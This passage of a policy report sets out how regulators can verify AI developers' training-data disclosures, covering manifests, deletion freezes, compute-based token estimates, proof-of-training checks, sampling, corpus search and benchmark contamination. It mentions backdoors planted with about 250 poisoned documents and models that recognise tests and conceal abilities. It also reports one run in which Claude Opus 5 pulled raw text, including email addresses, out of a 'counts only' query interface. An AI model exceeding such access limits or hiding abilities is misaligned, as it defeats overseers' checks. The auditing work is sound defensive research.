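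Researchers who study online platforms have struggled for years to get complete and accurate data from companies. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists cases in which companies delayed or never gave access that they had promised or that the law required. Some of the data they did share contained errors serious enough to undermine published research. Careless mistakes can spoil an analysis as much as deception can, and the same checks can reveal both.

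The authority should demand a manifest, halt deletion, compare the manifest with the developer's other records, and then test samples of the data against the model.

### The manifest and the freeze on deletion

The most useful item in a manifest is each file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing one character produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. If the developer supplies the manifest in March and inspectors open the files in June, the inspectors can recompute the codes and compare them with the manifest to see whether any file has changed.

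Fingerprints can't show that the list was complete or that the developer trained on those files. A manifest written after the request arrived is only the developer's claim. A manifest that software produced automatically during training is much better evidence, because the developer had less reason to falsify it then.

The authority also needs the version of the filtering code that ran and the mixing proportions the developer used, since developers discard much of their raw text and repeat some sources more than others. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe a model trained on 61 billion tokens repeated 164 times, or about 10 trillion in total, so a list of its files alone would account for less than a hundredth of the tokens it processed.

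The European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 help a little with careless submissions. Documents sent digitally need a qualified electronic signature. The Commission treats unusable files as not received, so a company cannot meet a deadline by sending them, but the Commission must give the sender a chance to fix them.

A regulator should order the developer to stop deleting data in the same letter that demands a manifest, but even that can be too late. OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on Books1 and Books2, two datasets obtained from LibGen, an online library of pirated books. OpenAI stopped using them in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022, more than a year before the Authors Guild sued, according to a timeline by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). They are the only training datasets that OpenAI says it has deleted, according to a ruling by the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, quoted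 by LegalReader. OpenAI first gave "non-use" as the reason and later claimed that its reasons were legally privileged. The judge ordered it to disclose its internal communications about the deletion (Hershberger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets*). Those messages may explain the decision, but they are a poor substitute for the deleted data.

A duty to keep records therefore has to apply before any investigation starts. Developers can object that the law also gives them reasons to delete. ChatGPT Is Eating the World points out that Judge Alsup faulted Anthropic for storing books permanently after training, while Judge Wang held that OpenAI's deletion could be evidence of wilful infringement. A retention rule could ease this conflict by letting developers delete disputed works if they keep the fingerprints and source records. An authority with an identical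 copy of a file could still check whether the file had been in the set, but it could not search the deleted text for anything else.

Under EU law, Article 75a lets the AI Office order the retention of records for the AI systems it supervises, but neither Article 91 nor the July rules give it that power for general-purpose models. The rules do allow urgent interim measures, which might include a retention order, but only where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data on its chatbot Grok until the end of the year, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* explains that the Commission relied on the Digital Services Act. The powers it used cover very large online platforms.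 If a developer runs no such platform, the AI Office's best option is probably to demand the manifest immediately, so that it can detect any later deletion.

Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), a law firm's advice to businesses, warns that traditional preservation notices miss short-lived and system-generated data. In AI development, such data include the attempts and scores from reinforcement learning, the logs of the program that feeds data to the model, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If a freeze notice mentions only "training data", automatic deletion of all three may continue.

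### Comparing the manifest with other records

Data leave traces in records that companies keep for other purposes. Training logs can show which files the software opened, and storage bills show roughly how much data the company held each month. Invoices record licences from publishers, payments to labelling firms and purchases of reinforcement-learning tasks. If a company paid for a collection of medical texts that does not appear on the manifest, it has to explain why. It may have bought the texts and never used them, in which case the training logs should contain no trace of them. To falsify a manifest without being caught, a developer would have to make it agree with all these records, including some that other companies hold.

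A developer acting in good faith may still be unable to produce the data. Some web datasets circulate as lists of addresses, and the pages at those addresses change or disappear, so downloading them again gives a different dataset, whose fingerprints won't match. If the text came from a public archive such as Common Crawl, which stores regular snapshots of the web, the authority can fetch the same snapshot, run the developer's filtering code on a sample and compare the output with the delivered files. This also tests whether the developer supplied the right filtering code.

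Gaps are most likely for older models. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, the European Commission does not require retraining or unlearning where information about the data is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. But the provider must disclose and justify such gaps in its copyright policy and its public summary of training content. Providers of these models have until August 2027 to comply. After that, a regulator told that old data are missing can check whether the provider has already disclosed this publicly.

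Suppliers, such as labelling firms and companies that host reinforcement-learning environments, hold some of the data, but Article 91 lets the Commission question only the model's provider. The manifest should therefore name the holder of each dataset and the contract terms under which the developer can retrieve it. A supplier's own list of what it delivered is a useful check on the developer's version.

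For model-generated data, the authority needs the stored outputs, the name and version of the model that generated them, the prompts, and the rule for choosing which outputs to keep. Generating the material again is no substitute, because language models normally choose their tokens partly at random and the same prompts would produce different text. If the developer denies using a particular generator, tests on the finished model may help. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) describes a test for images that correctly classified 98.8 per cent of suspect models when the generator in question was Stable Diffusion v1.4. The test checks for a named generator, so it would not uncover a source that nobody suspected.

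### Estimating the missing tokens

The amount of computing used in training gives a rough check on the size of the whole delivery. For a large dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the Commission's guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of computing operations, P the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the weights should change.

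Take a dense model with 200 billion parameters, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Then

D ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 2 × 10¹¹) = 10¹³,

or 10 trillion tokens. If the developer delivered 6 trillion, it has 4 trillion to explain.

The authority should check the developer's figure for C independently, because a company that hid data could lower the figure to match. The guidelines also give a formula based on hardware: the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assumes 50 per cent utilisation. At those rates, 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations take about 6.7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 28 days. The chip-hours recorded in cluster logs and cloud invoices should be close to that total. The weak point is the utilisation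 figure, since at 40 per cent the same chip-hours would imply only 8 trillion tokens.

Several other things can change the answer:

| What the authority learns about the example model | Tokens implied |
|---|---|
| Dense, and all computing went on training with the corpus | 10 trillion |
| The same, but the computing figure may be wrong by 30 per cent | 7 to 13 trillion |
| A quarter of the computing went on reinforcement learning | 7.5 trillion |
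| Sparse, with only 20 billion parameters active per token | 100 trillion |

The Commission allows a 30 per cent margin of error in providers' own estimates. The bottom of that range is 7 trillion tokens, so a delivery of 6 trillion is incomplete, but one of 7.5 trillion might be complete. Sparse models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula has to use the number of active parameters. Using the total would leave most of the data out of the estimate. In reinforcement learning, some of the computing is used to generate the model's own attempts, which were never part of the corpus.

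Repeated passes over the data cause a different problem, because the formula counts every token the model processed, including repeats. A developer can therefore explain a shortfall in the data it disclosed by saying that it used 4 trillion of its 6 trillion tokens twice. Repeating data is common, but the claim could also hide missing data. The mixing proportions and training logs should show whether the tokens were repeated.

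Model-generated data can distort the figure even more. For the most advanced models, the Commission's definition of training compute includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer threw away. Suppose a developer generates ten samples for each one it keeps, using a model as large as the one it is training. Generation then takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, compared with 6 for training on it. An authority that put the total into the formula would badly overestimate the dataset's size, so it should ask for compute figures by stage.

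This check can only find very large omissions. The 4.5 billion tokens of agent records described earlier are less than 0.05 per cent of 10 trillion, so a developer could leave out an entire fine-tuning set unnoticed. The check can also reveal excess data. If a developer delivered 15 trillion tokens for this model, it cannot have trained on all of them and may have padded the delivery with harmless text.

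### Proving which data produced a model

To find smaller discrepancies, the authority has to check the data against the model's weights. Membership inference looks for signs that a finished model was trained on a given text, but those signs are often stronger just after training on that text. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) used this effect in an early proposal for "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer shows an outside verifier which data produced a model.

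The developer commits to the data before training. It computes a fingerprint of every item, combines these with a random number of its own, and computes a fingerprint of the result. This final fingerprint determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item would change the entire order, so it is very hard to find a different dataset that would produce the same model through honest training. The developer then hands over the data, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints.

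The verifier recomputes the code and checks that the starting weights and data order follow from it. Next, it samples about 1 per cent of the data and measures how well each checkpoint predicts them. For an item d and a checkpoint W, the measure of memorisation is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d,

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the developer really trained on d between two checkpoints, M should jump from one to the next. Finally, the verifier retrains a few segments of the run from the saved checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with those reported. Small differences are normal, because hardware introduces some noise.

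Choi and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It exposed transcripts that joined two separate training runs, and fake checkpoints made by averaging others. It could also detect small amounts of data that the developer claimed to have trained on but had not. The new tests used 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting retraining. For the 200-billion-parameter example, that would be about 88,000 chip-hours, or $175,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, which a regulator could afford for an important case.

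Undeclared data are harder to find, because the verifier cannot test for memorisation of texts it has never seen and has to retrain a segment that contains them. If the developer slipped extra data into 100 of 1,000 segments and the verifier retrained ten at random, it would have about a 65 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the 100. If the extra data were in a single segment, the chance would be 1 per cent. Adding a lot of data to one segment makes the weights move suspiciously far, but a developer can avoid this by adding only a modest amount or by leaving out the same amount of declared data. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist in advance.

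Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check individual training steps instead of segments. Their software records fingerprints of the data and the weights at each update, in a signed chain that breaks if anyone edits it later. It then replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts needed for effective poisoning. In their main multi-chip tests, training took at most 19 per cent longer with the software.

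Those tests spread the tampering evenly through the run, which makes it easier to catch. If each update has an independent 1 per cent chance of being replayed, the chance of detection is 95 per cent for 300 dishonest updates but only 1 per cent for a single one. Even one update can contain a lot of data. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, each update processed 491,520 tokens, enough for more than 1,000 tokens on each of GPQA's 448 science questions. The practical version of the software also assumes that a developer with full control of its own machines cannot tamper with the small program that signs the records, which is a lot to assume about a company with expert engineers and a strong reason to cheat.

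Both methods require preparation before training, so a regulator cannot apply them in full to an existing model. It can still run the memorisation tests and rerun segments of training if the developer kept its checkpoints and data order, which is another reason to name these in the freeze.

Choi and colleagues' procedure also shows the verifier everything. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this, because they convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to a dataset and weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and then answers auditors' queries about them. This is close to what a regulator wants, but proving every step is extremely slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters.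 If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 200 billion parameters would need up to five and a half hours per update, and long runs have many thousands of updates.

Proofs that require less computation also verify less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation they require does not depend on the length of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops such a proof for language models, using a method that keeps the weights secret. These proofs can confirm a claimed test result, but a developer could produce one without declaring any training documents, so a regulator should not accept one as evidence that the dataset is complete.

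### Samples that the company chooses

Authorities will often receive a sample instead of the full data, and a company that picks the sample can pick a flattering one. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies how flattering such a sample can be, using the disparate impact ratio. This ratio divides the rate of favourable decisions for the less favoured group by the rate for the more favoured one. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.8 is a common legal minimum.

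The researchers took seven datasets on which a model's fairness ratio fell below 0.8 and built samples that looked fairer while staying statistically close to the full data. They drew many samples and kept those that passed all seven tests for manipulation. With samples of 10 per cent of the data, they raised the ratio above 0.8 on three of the seven datasets without detection. On one of these, a bank fraud dataset, the ratio rose from 0.35 to 1, because only about 1 per cent of cases had the outcome being measured and changing a few of them was enough.

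Larger samples made cheating harder. With a 20 per cent sample, the best undetected ratio on the bank data fell to 0.80, and on a dataset about public health coverage the tests detected every improvement. Lafargue and colleagues consider a large sample the most effective protection in practice, and they also recommend combining several tests and not letting the company choose the sample freely. Their tests compare the sample with the full dataset, so an authority that never sees the full data cannot run them. Such an authority should at least draw the sample itself, by picking random entries from a manifest that the developer has already submitted.

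An authority can also use its own data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies auditors who collect a labelled dataset and use it to judge whether a company's answers are plausible. For a hiring tool, the dataset could contain job applications that independent recruiters have assessed. The auditor has to keep the dataset private, or the company can prepare answers that fit it.

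Complete and genuine data can still mislead a regulator if the company trained many models and showed only the best-looking one. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) finds that most audits miss this kind of selection, because retraining with the same code and data reproduces the chosen model exactly as declared. An auditor with both the code and the data can, though, catch a developer that edited the weights by hand. To address selection, the paper suggests making developers register in advance how they will search for a model, and then comparing the result with the plan. If there is no plan, the regulator can ask for a list of all training runs, including abandoned ones.

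### Fines for false answers

Technical checks can miss small omissions. The fines for false or incomplete answers to an Article 91 request make such omissions riskier for the company. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the European Commission can still hold the company fully responsible for what they send.

How well a fine deters depends on the chance of being caught. If fines are capped at 3 per cent of turnover, a company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million. With a 1 per cent chance of being caught, its expected fine is at most €3 million, which may be less than the cost of admitting to a pirated dataset. With a 65 per cent chance, as in the retraining example above, the expected fine is up to €195 million. Even imperfect checks therefore make penalties much more credible.

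A company that lies also risks being penalised years later. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it based its decision on incomplete or misleading answers. Evidence of a false answer may well come from an employee rather than a technical test. For example, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the newspapers suing OpenAI cite an employee's deposition in their motion for sanctions.

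Fines work best against clear falsehoods, so companies have a reason to be vague. *Adversarial Multiplicity* assumes that developers will avoid outright fabrication but may describe a manipulation as "post-processing" or "model search", which is harder to punish. The authority should therefore ask questions that leave little room for vague answers. For example, it could require the company to confirm that the manifest lists every dataset used to update the weights of a named model version, at any stage of training, and to list each exception with its size and the reason it is missing.

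## Sampling and searching data too large to read

Even with good evidence that a corpus is complete, a regulator can read only a tiny part of it. It can read a random sample, search for exact strings, or run software that classifies every document. A random sample shows how common something is, but it will nearly always miss material found in only a few documents per million. Exact search finds every copy of a string, but the regulator has to know the string in advance. A classifier can find material whose wording the regulator doesn't know, but over a billion documents even a low error rate produces a great many mistakes.

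### China's sampling test

A Chinese national standard requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to sample their training data. The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Before a company collects data from a source, it must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source. It must then sample the collected data, and may not train on them if they exceed the same limit. Illegal and unhealthy content covers 29 types of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, pornography, discrimination and breaches of copyright or privacy.

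An appendix describes how to test the data after filtering. For each type of data (text, images, audio and video), people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software using keywords or classifiers also checks at least 10 per cent of all the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must pass.

Companies run these tests on their own data. Officials and outside evaluators can use the same methods, but the standard does not specify what a company must send the regulator. To check the 5 per cent rule, an evaluator following the appendix reviews at least a tenth of the company's sampling records without drawing new samples. An official who did only this would see only the company's account of its data. The appendix is for reference only, and the editors of the English translation consider it unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter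 measures are.

A sample of 4,000 is large enough for a 96 per cent threshold. If 4 per cent of the sample is bad, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the test can reliably distinguish a corpus with 3 per cent bad material from one with 5 per cent. But a corpus of a billion documents could pass with 40 million bad ones.

The 5 per cent rule for sources is weaker because it sets no minimum sample size. If a company checks 100 items from a source in which 8 per cent of items are bad, it will find five or fewer bad ones, and so accept the source, nearly one time in five. With 1,000 items that would almost never happen. A whole open-source dataset can also count as one source, so a dataset that combines a thousand websites of equal size would pass even if ten of them consisted entirely of banned material.

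For personal data the standard allows no failures. None of 4,000 random items may contain personal information unless the person consented or the law otherwise allows it. If a share p of the corpus breaks this rule, the chance of drawing n acceptable items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/4000 = 0.075 per cent.

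In a corpus of a billion documents, that still allows 750,000 violations.

The automated check covers so much data that sampling error hardly matters, but it may repeat the errors of the company's own filter. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports two searches for toxic language in C4, a public web corpus already filtered by keyword. A word list flagged 0.01 per cent of the documents, while a classifier flagged 5.75 per cent. A company that tests its data with the keywords it used to filter them will pass almost regardless of what is left, so the regulator should use its own word list and classifier.

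### Rare documents and where to look for them

Some faults involve far fewer documents than any of these thresholds. Researchers have planted a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, with about 250 poisoned documents. To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of 250 from a billion, an examiner needs a sample of about

3 × 10⁹ / 250 = 12 million documents.

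Reading the documents at a minute each would take one person about 110 working years. Readers must also recognise a bad document when they see it. If they overlook half of the bad documents they read, the sample has to be twice as large to give the same chance of finding one.

An examiner can improve these odds by stratifying, which means dividing the corpus into parts and sampling each one separately. Suppose all 250 documents came from one website that supplied a million pages. One page in 4,000 from that website would be bad, and a sample of 12,000 would probably include at least one. But this works only if the examiner has some reason to suspect that website. If there are a thousand sources of that size and no reason to suspect any of them, taking 12,000 pages from each comes to 12 million again. Sensible places to start are websites that anyone can edit, new suppliers, and sources that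 grew suddenly.

Common faults are often concentrated too, which an overall average hides. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured pollution, mainly pornography and gambling spam, in 11 open Chinese corpora. Among tokens of at least three Chinese characters, the polluted share ranged from 0.5 per cent in the cleanest corpus to 83 per cent in the worst. In snapshots of the Chinese pages in Common Crawl, it was 35 per cent in 2024 and 80 per cent in 2026.

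Dates can reveal that many documents came from a single operation. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) examined the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public web corpus. A network of machine-generated spam pages made up 5.3 per cent of the documents. It was almost absent before 2022 but accounted for 38.7 per cent of one crawl in 2023. Its pages were longer than average, so it supplied 12.3 per cent of the words. To estimate such material's share of training, an examiner should therefore sample documents in proportion to their length multiplied by the number of times the developer repeated them.

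That weighting would nearly exclude the later stages of training, so they need samples of their own. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contain about 3.2 billion documents. Only 1.7 million of them belong to the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning stages. A simple random sample of 4,000 documents would include about two of these. If the examiner instead drew 4,000 from these stages alone and found nothing wrong, at most about 1,300 bad documents could plausibly remain there.

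### Finding search terms, and counting them

An examiner who doesn't know what to search for can get ideas from a sample. Zhang and colleagues used the procedure that developers use to build a model's vocabulary, which repeatedly merges pieces of text that often occur together. Frequent spam phrases became single tokens without anyone listing them beforehand. A language model sorted the tokens into categories using web search results, and was right about 97 per cent of the time on a test set.

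With a sample of 0.25 per cent, the estimated share of each category differed from the full result by about 4 per cent on average, and the analysis ran 148 times faster. But the sample missed 23 per cent of the tokens found in the full corpus, so sampling is better for measuring categories than for compiling a complete list of phrases. A list built from one corpus also works poorly on another, because 96 per cent of the roughly 107,000 polluted tokens appeared in only one of the 11 corpora. The Chinese standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, but such a library could miss most of the spam in a corpus it was not built for.

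Elazar and colleagues built a toolkit, What's In My Big Data, for counting and searching the contents of large corpora. The counting tool goes through the whole corpus and tallies features such as document lengths, web domains and duplicates. The search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index of a book. The researchers applied the toolkit to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes.

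Counting what a large corpus contains is cheap. C4, a public corpus, has 365 million documents and takes up 839 gigabytes. A full set of analyses took 47 hours on one rented machine and cost $443, not including the search index. Finding the duplicates cost $1.40. If the cost grew in proportion to size, the same analyses of a 10-trillion-token corpus, about 40 terabytes of text, would cost around $21,000. Such analyses can also expose serious problems early. For example, about half the documents in RedPajama, another public corpus, were duplicates.

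### Exact search at full scale

For long phrases, newer tools use a suffix array. The software lists every position in the corpus and sorts the positions alphabetically by the text that follows them. All the positions followed by "the patient was given" are then next to each other. To find them, the program checks which half of the list the phrase belongs in, then repeats the check within that half. In a trillion tokens this takes about 40 steps. The length of the matching stretch is the number of times the phrase occurs.

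*Infini-gram* (2024) applied this to 5 trillion tokens. Its index takes seven bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes, and on RedPajama it counted a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed index, which keeps only every 32nd entry of the sorted list and works out the others as needed. This makes the index much smaller but slower to search.

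*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that also finds near matches. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also returns "olympic gold medallist" and "olympics silver medalist". The tool represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. It collects words similar to the first word of the query, keeps those that occur in the corpus, adds candidates for the second word, and discards combinations that never occur. Without this pruning, the number of combinations would grow far too quickly.

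| Tool | Text indexed | Index size | Time to build on one machine | Time per query | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | 6.7 TB (1.4 trillion tokens) | 9.9 TB, plus the text | 61 hours | 11 milliseconds | Yoneda and colleagues |
| infini-gram mini | 46 TB | 20 TB, text included | 50 days | Up to 0.4 seconds for short strings, 25 for very long ones | Xu and colleagues |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 6.7 TB (1.4 trillion tokens) | 21.6 TB, text included | 54 hours | 0.34 milliseconds exact, 0.28 seconds for near matches | Yoneda and colleagues |

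Yoneda and colleagues report the time within which 95 per cent of queries finished, while Xu and colleagues report average times. Zhang and colleagues cite a newer figure for infini-gram mini, 83 terabytes indexed in 99 days. Indexing is easy to split across machines, and Xu and colleagues estimate that 75 machines could have built their index in 19 hours.

On these figures, a compressed index of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take up about 18 terabytes and take about six weeks to build on one machine. At an assumed $10 an hour, that would cost roughly $10,500, which is small compared with the cost of training a model on that much text. A developer without a search tool could build one within days of a request by using several machines. Anyone who holds the index can reconstruct the text, so it needs the same protection as the corpus, and a rule against taking copies of the data out of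 the building has to cover it too.

If an exact search finds nothing, that string is not in the indexed text, but a slightly different version may be. Elazar and colleagues compared S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, with peS2o, a cleaned version of it. They found no identical documents, because the two collections format papers' sections differently. An examiner should search for several short passages from a document instead of the whole document, and first test this method on a document known to be in the corpus.

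OLMoTrace works in the opposite direction, from a model's answer back to its training data. It uses an extended version of infini-gram and proceeds in five steps:

1. From each position in the answer, it finds the longest run of words that appears verbatim in the training data.
2. It keeps the runs least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and contain unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run.
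4. It merges overlapping runs and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer.

If a chatbot gives a dangerous instruction, an investigator can use the tool that Liu and colleagues evaluated to check whether the same words were in its training data. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the tool's first three steps, which take most of the computing, took about 4.5 seconds on a machine without specialised AI chips. Another language model judged 63 per cent of the top-ranked documents relevant. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the same thing from many other pages that worded it differently.

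### Classifiers and false alarms

The simplest classifiers are patterns, such as four numbers separated by dots for an internet address. Elazar and colleagues checked 100 random matches for each pattern in each corpus. In RedPajama, 94 per cent of the apparent phone numbers were real, compared with 7 per cent in a collection of image captions. Only 30 per cent of the apparent internet addresses in RedPajama were real. Software version numbers such as 10.0.0.163 have the same form. A count of matches is therefore hard to interpret until somebody has checked a sample of them from that corpus.

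False alarms are a bigger problem when the material being sought is rare. A classifier that wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless documents raises about a million false alarms in a corpus of a billion. If the corpus contains 250 harmful documents and the classifier flags them all, only about one flagged document in 4,000 is harmful.

For common material, an examiner can correct for the errors. Let p be the true share of bad documents, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and a the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. The total share it flags is

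f = rp + a(1 − p), so p = (f − a) / (r − a).

Suppose the classifier catches 90 per cent of the relevant documents (r) and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest (a). If it flags 2 per cent of the corpus, the true share is about 2.1 per cent, and doubling a would lower that estimate only to 2.0 per cent. If it flags 0.11 per cent, the formula gives a true share of 0.011 per cent, or 110,000 documents in a billion. But if a were really 0.11 per cent, false alarms could account for everything flagged, and the corpus might contain no relevant documents. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent to within a tenth of its value would require labelling nearly 400,000 documents by hand, so the flagged share is a poor guide to the amount of very rare material.

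Computing is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI trained a small language model to label web pages by topic, type, difficulty and quality. It labelled 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 chip-hours, using 512 chips for about a week. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $180,000, or less than $8 per million documents. The model's agreement with other annotators was within 3 per cent of that of a model 64 times its size. The labels were mostly broad categories, so the result does not show that such a small model could recognise a subtle security flaw in computer code.

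### Language models as readers

By 2026, a regulator could afford to have a much more capable model read a large sample. Šuppa and colleagues measured a cost of $3.42 per thousand documents for Claude Sonnet 5 to read the first 400 characters of each. At that price, the sample of 12 million described above would cost about $41,000, and the full billion about $3.4 million. The sample would contain about three of the 250 bad documents. The model would miss anything after the first 400 characters, and if it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the other documents, it would produce 12,000 false alarms.

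Using the capable model only on documents that a small classifier has flagged costs less. If the classifier flags a million documents, the larger model can check them all for about $3,400. If it wrongly keeps 0.1 per cent, people will need a few days to read the roughly one thousand false alarms. If each stage catches 90 per cent of the bad documents, the two stages together find about 200 of the 250. This calculation optimistically assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, when they will often miss the same documents.

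Šuppa and colleagues mainly tested a different approach, in which the model looks for anything systematically wrong in the corpus, writes a rule to select the affected documents, and measures how many there are. The model could run statistical queries over all 26.5 million Slovak documents but could read at most 300 of them. Nobody told it which defects to expect. Three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and produced seven different rules.

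A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing which rule had selected them. For six of the rules, between 53 and 100 per cent of the labelled documents were defective, compared with 8 per cent in a random sample. For the seventh, the figure was 7 per cent, so that rule did no better than random sampling. The rules run over the whole corpus in under a second because they use information that earlier processing attached to each document. Having the model read the start of every document would have cost about $90,000, or $12,000 at the bare price per token.

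The agent was not clearly better than a simpler method. When the researchers gave the same model 300 documents whose language the corpus's software had been unsure about, it produced four rules that held up, for $1.03, while no run of the agent produced more than three. The agent's main advantage was that each of its rules came with an exact count for the whole corpus. Nobody knows what share of the corpus's defects either method found, and one person did all the labelling. A regulator can use such an agent to find problems cheaply, but a report of no problems is not evidence that the corpus is clean.

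The researchers had meant the experiment's statistical queries to return only totals, and every document read to count against the limit of 300. But in an additional run with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, three queries returned pieces of text, including email addresses, by grouping documents by their opening words and counting the groups. The researchers have since blocked such queries. A developer that gives a regulator remote access through a "counts only" interface should test it for this kind of leak.

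### Paraphrase, images and video

Exact search misses reworded text, and near-match search only partly solves the problem. SoftMatcha 2, for example, compares words one at a time, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". Renamed variables cause a similar problem in code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on such code and found that each new name broke the match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

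Some search systems convert each passage into a list of numbers and look for passages with similar lists, so they can find a paraphrase that shares almost no words with the original. Yoneda and colleagues describe the similarity these systems measure as coarse and topical. A search for one chemistry question may return thousands of pages about chemistry, and a language model or a person then has to decide which pages contain the question.

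The text tools above can search only the words attached to images and video. Elazar and colleagues' analysis of LAION-2B-en, a dataset of images and captions, covered the captions, so it would miss a harmful picture with a harmless caption. Cryptographic fingerprints find only exact copies. Perceptual fingerprints, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, can find altered copies of pictures that an authority already has, but not new pictures.

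The Chinese standard sets the same sample sizes for video as for text, although checking video is very different work. If the average video lasts five minutes, watching 4,000 videos takes 333 hours, or about nine working weeks. The automated check of 10 per cent needs a classifier that can process pictures and sound, because keywords can match only titles, descriptions and transcripts. An examiner can save time by using a model to check one frame every ten seconds, but this will usually miss a two-second scene.

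## Finding test questions in the training data

For contamination, the evaluation set is a ready-made list of search terms, so a regulator should demand it together with the training data.

### Why leaked questions matter for safety

If a test measures a dangerous ability, such as planning work on a virus, a score inflated by leaked answers overstates the danger, which is the safer error. An inflated score does more harm when it is used to support a claim of competence, for instance that a medical assistant can recognise an emergency.

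Contamination is more worrying in tests of safe behaviour. Many of these tests consist of published harmful requests that a model should refuse. If the fine-tuning data contain the same requests, each paired with a refusal, the model will probably pass but may still help a user who words a request differently. Training data can also include papers about a test, or transcripts of earlier models taking it. A model trained on these may recognise the test and behave better than usual or conceal an ability. Even a low score on a contaminated test of dangerous skills therefore needs further checking.

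Ordinary benchmarks can also affect safety decisions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes autonomous software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" level in one of the company's risk categories, so contamination of this benchmark could distort a risk rating.

### Matching word sequences

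*MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training corpus, sets out a typical procedure. The software first standardises the characters in each question, changes capitals to lower case, splits the text into words and drops common ones such as "the". It then lists every run of 13 consecutive words. It discards runs from exam instructions and other boilerplate, and runs that also occur in the part of the benchmark meant for training. Finally, it searches the training data for the remaining runs.

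An examiner can turn the matches into a score. A question of W words contains W − n + 1 runs of n words, so the overlap is

s = (runs found in the training data) / (W − n + 1),

and the examiner flags the question if s is above a chosen threshold.

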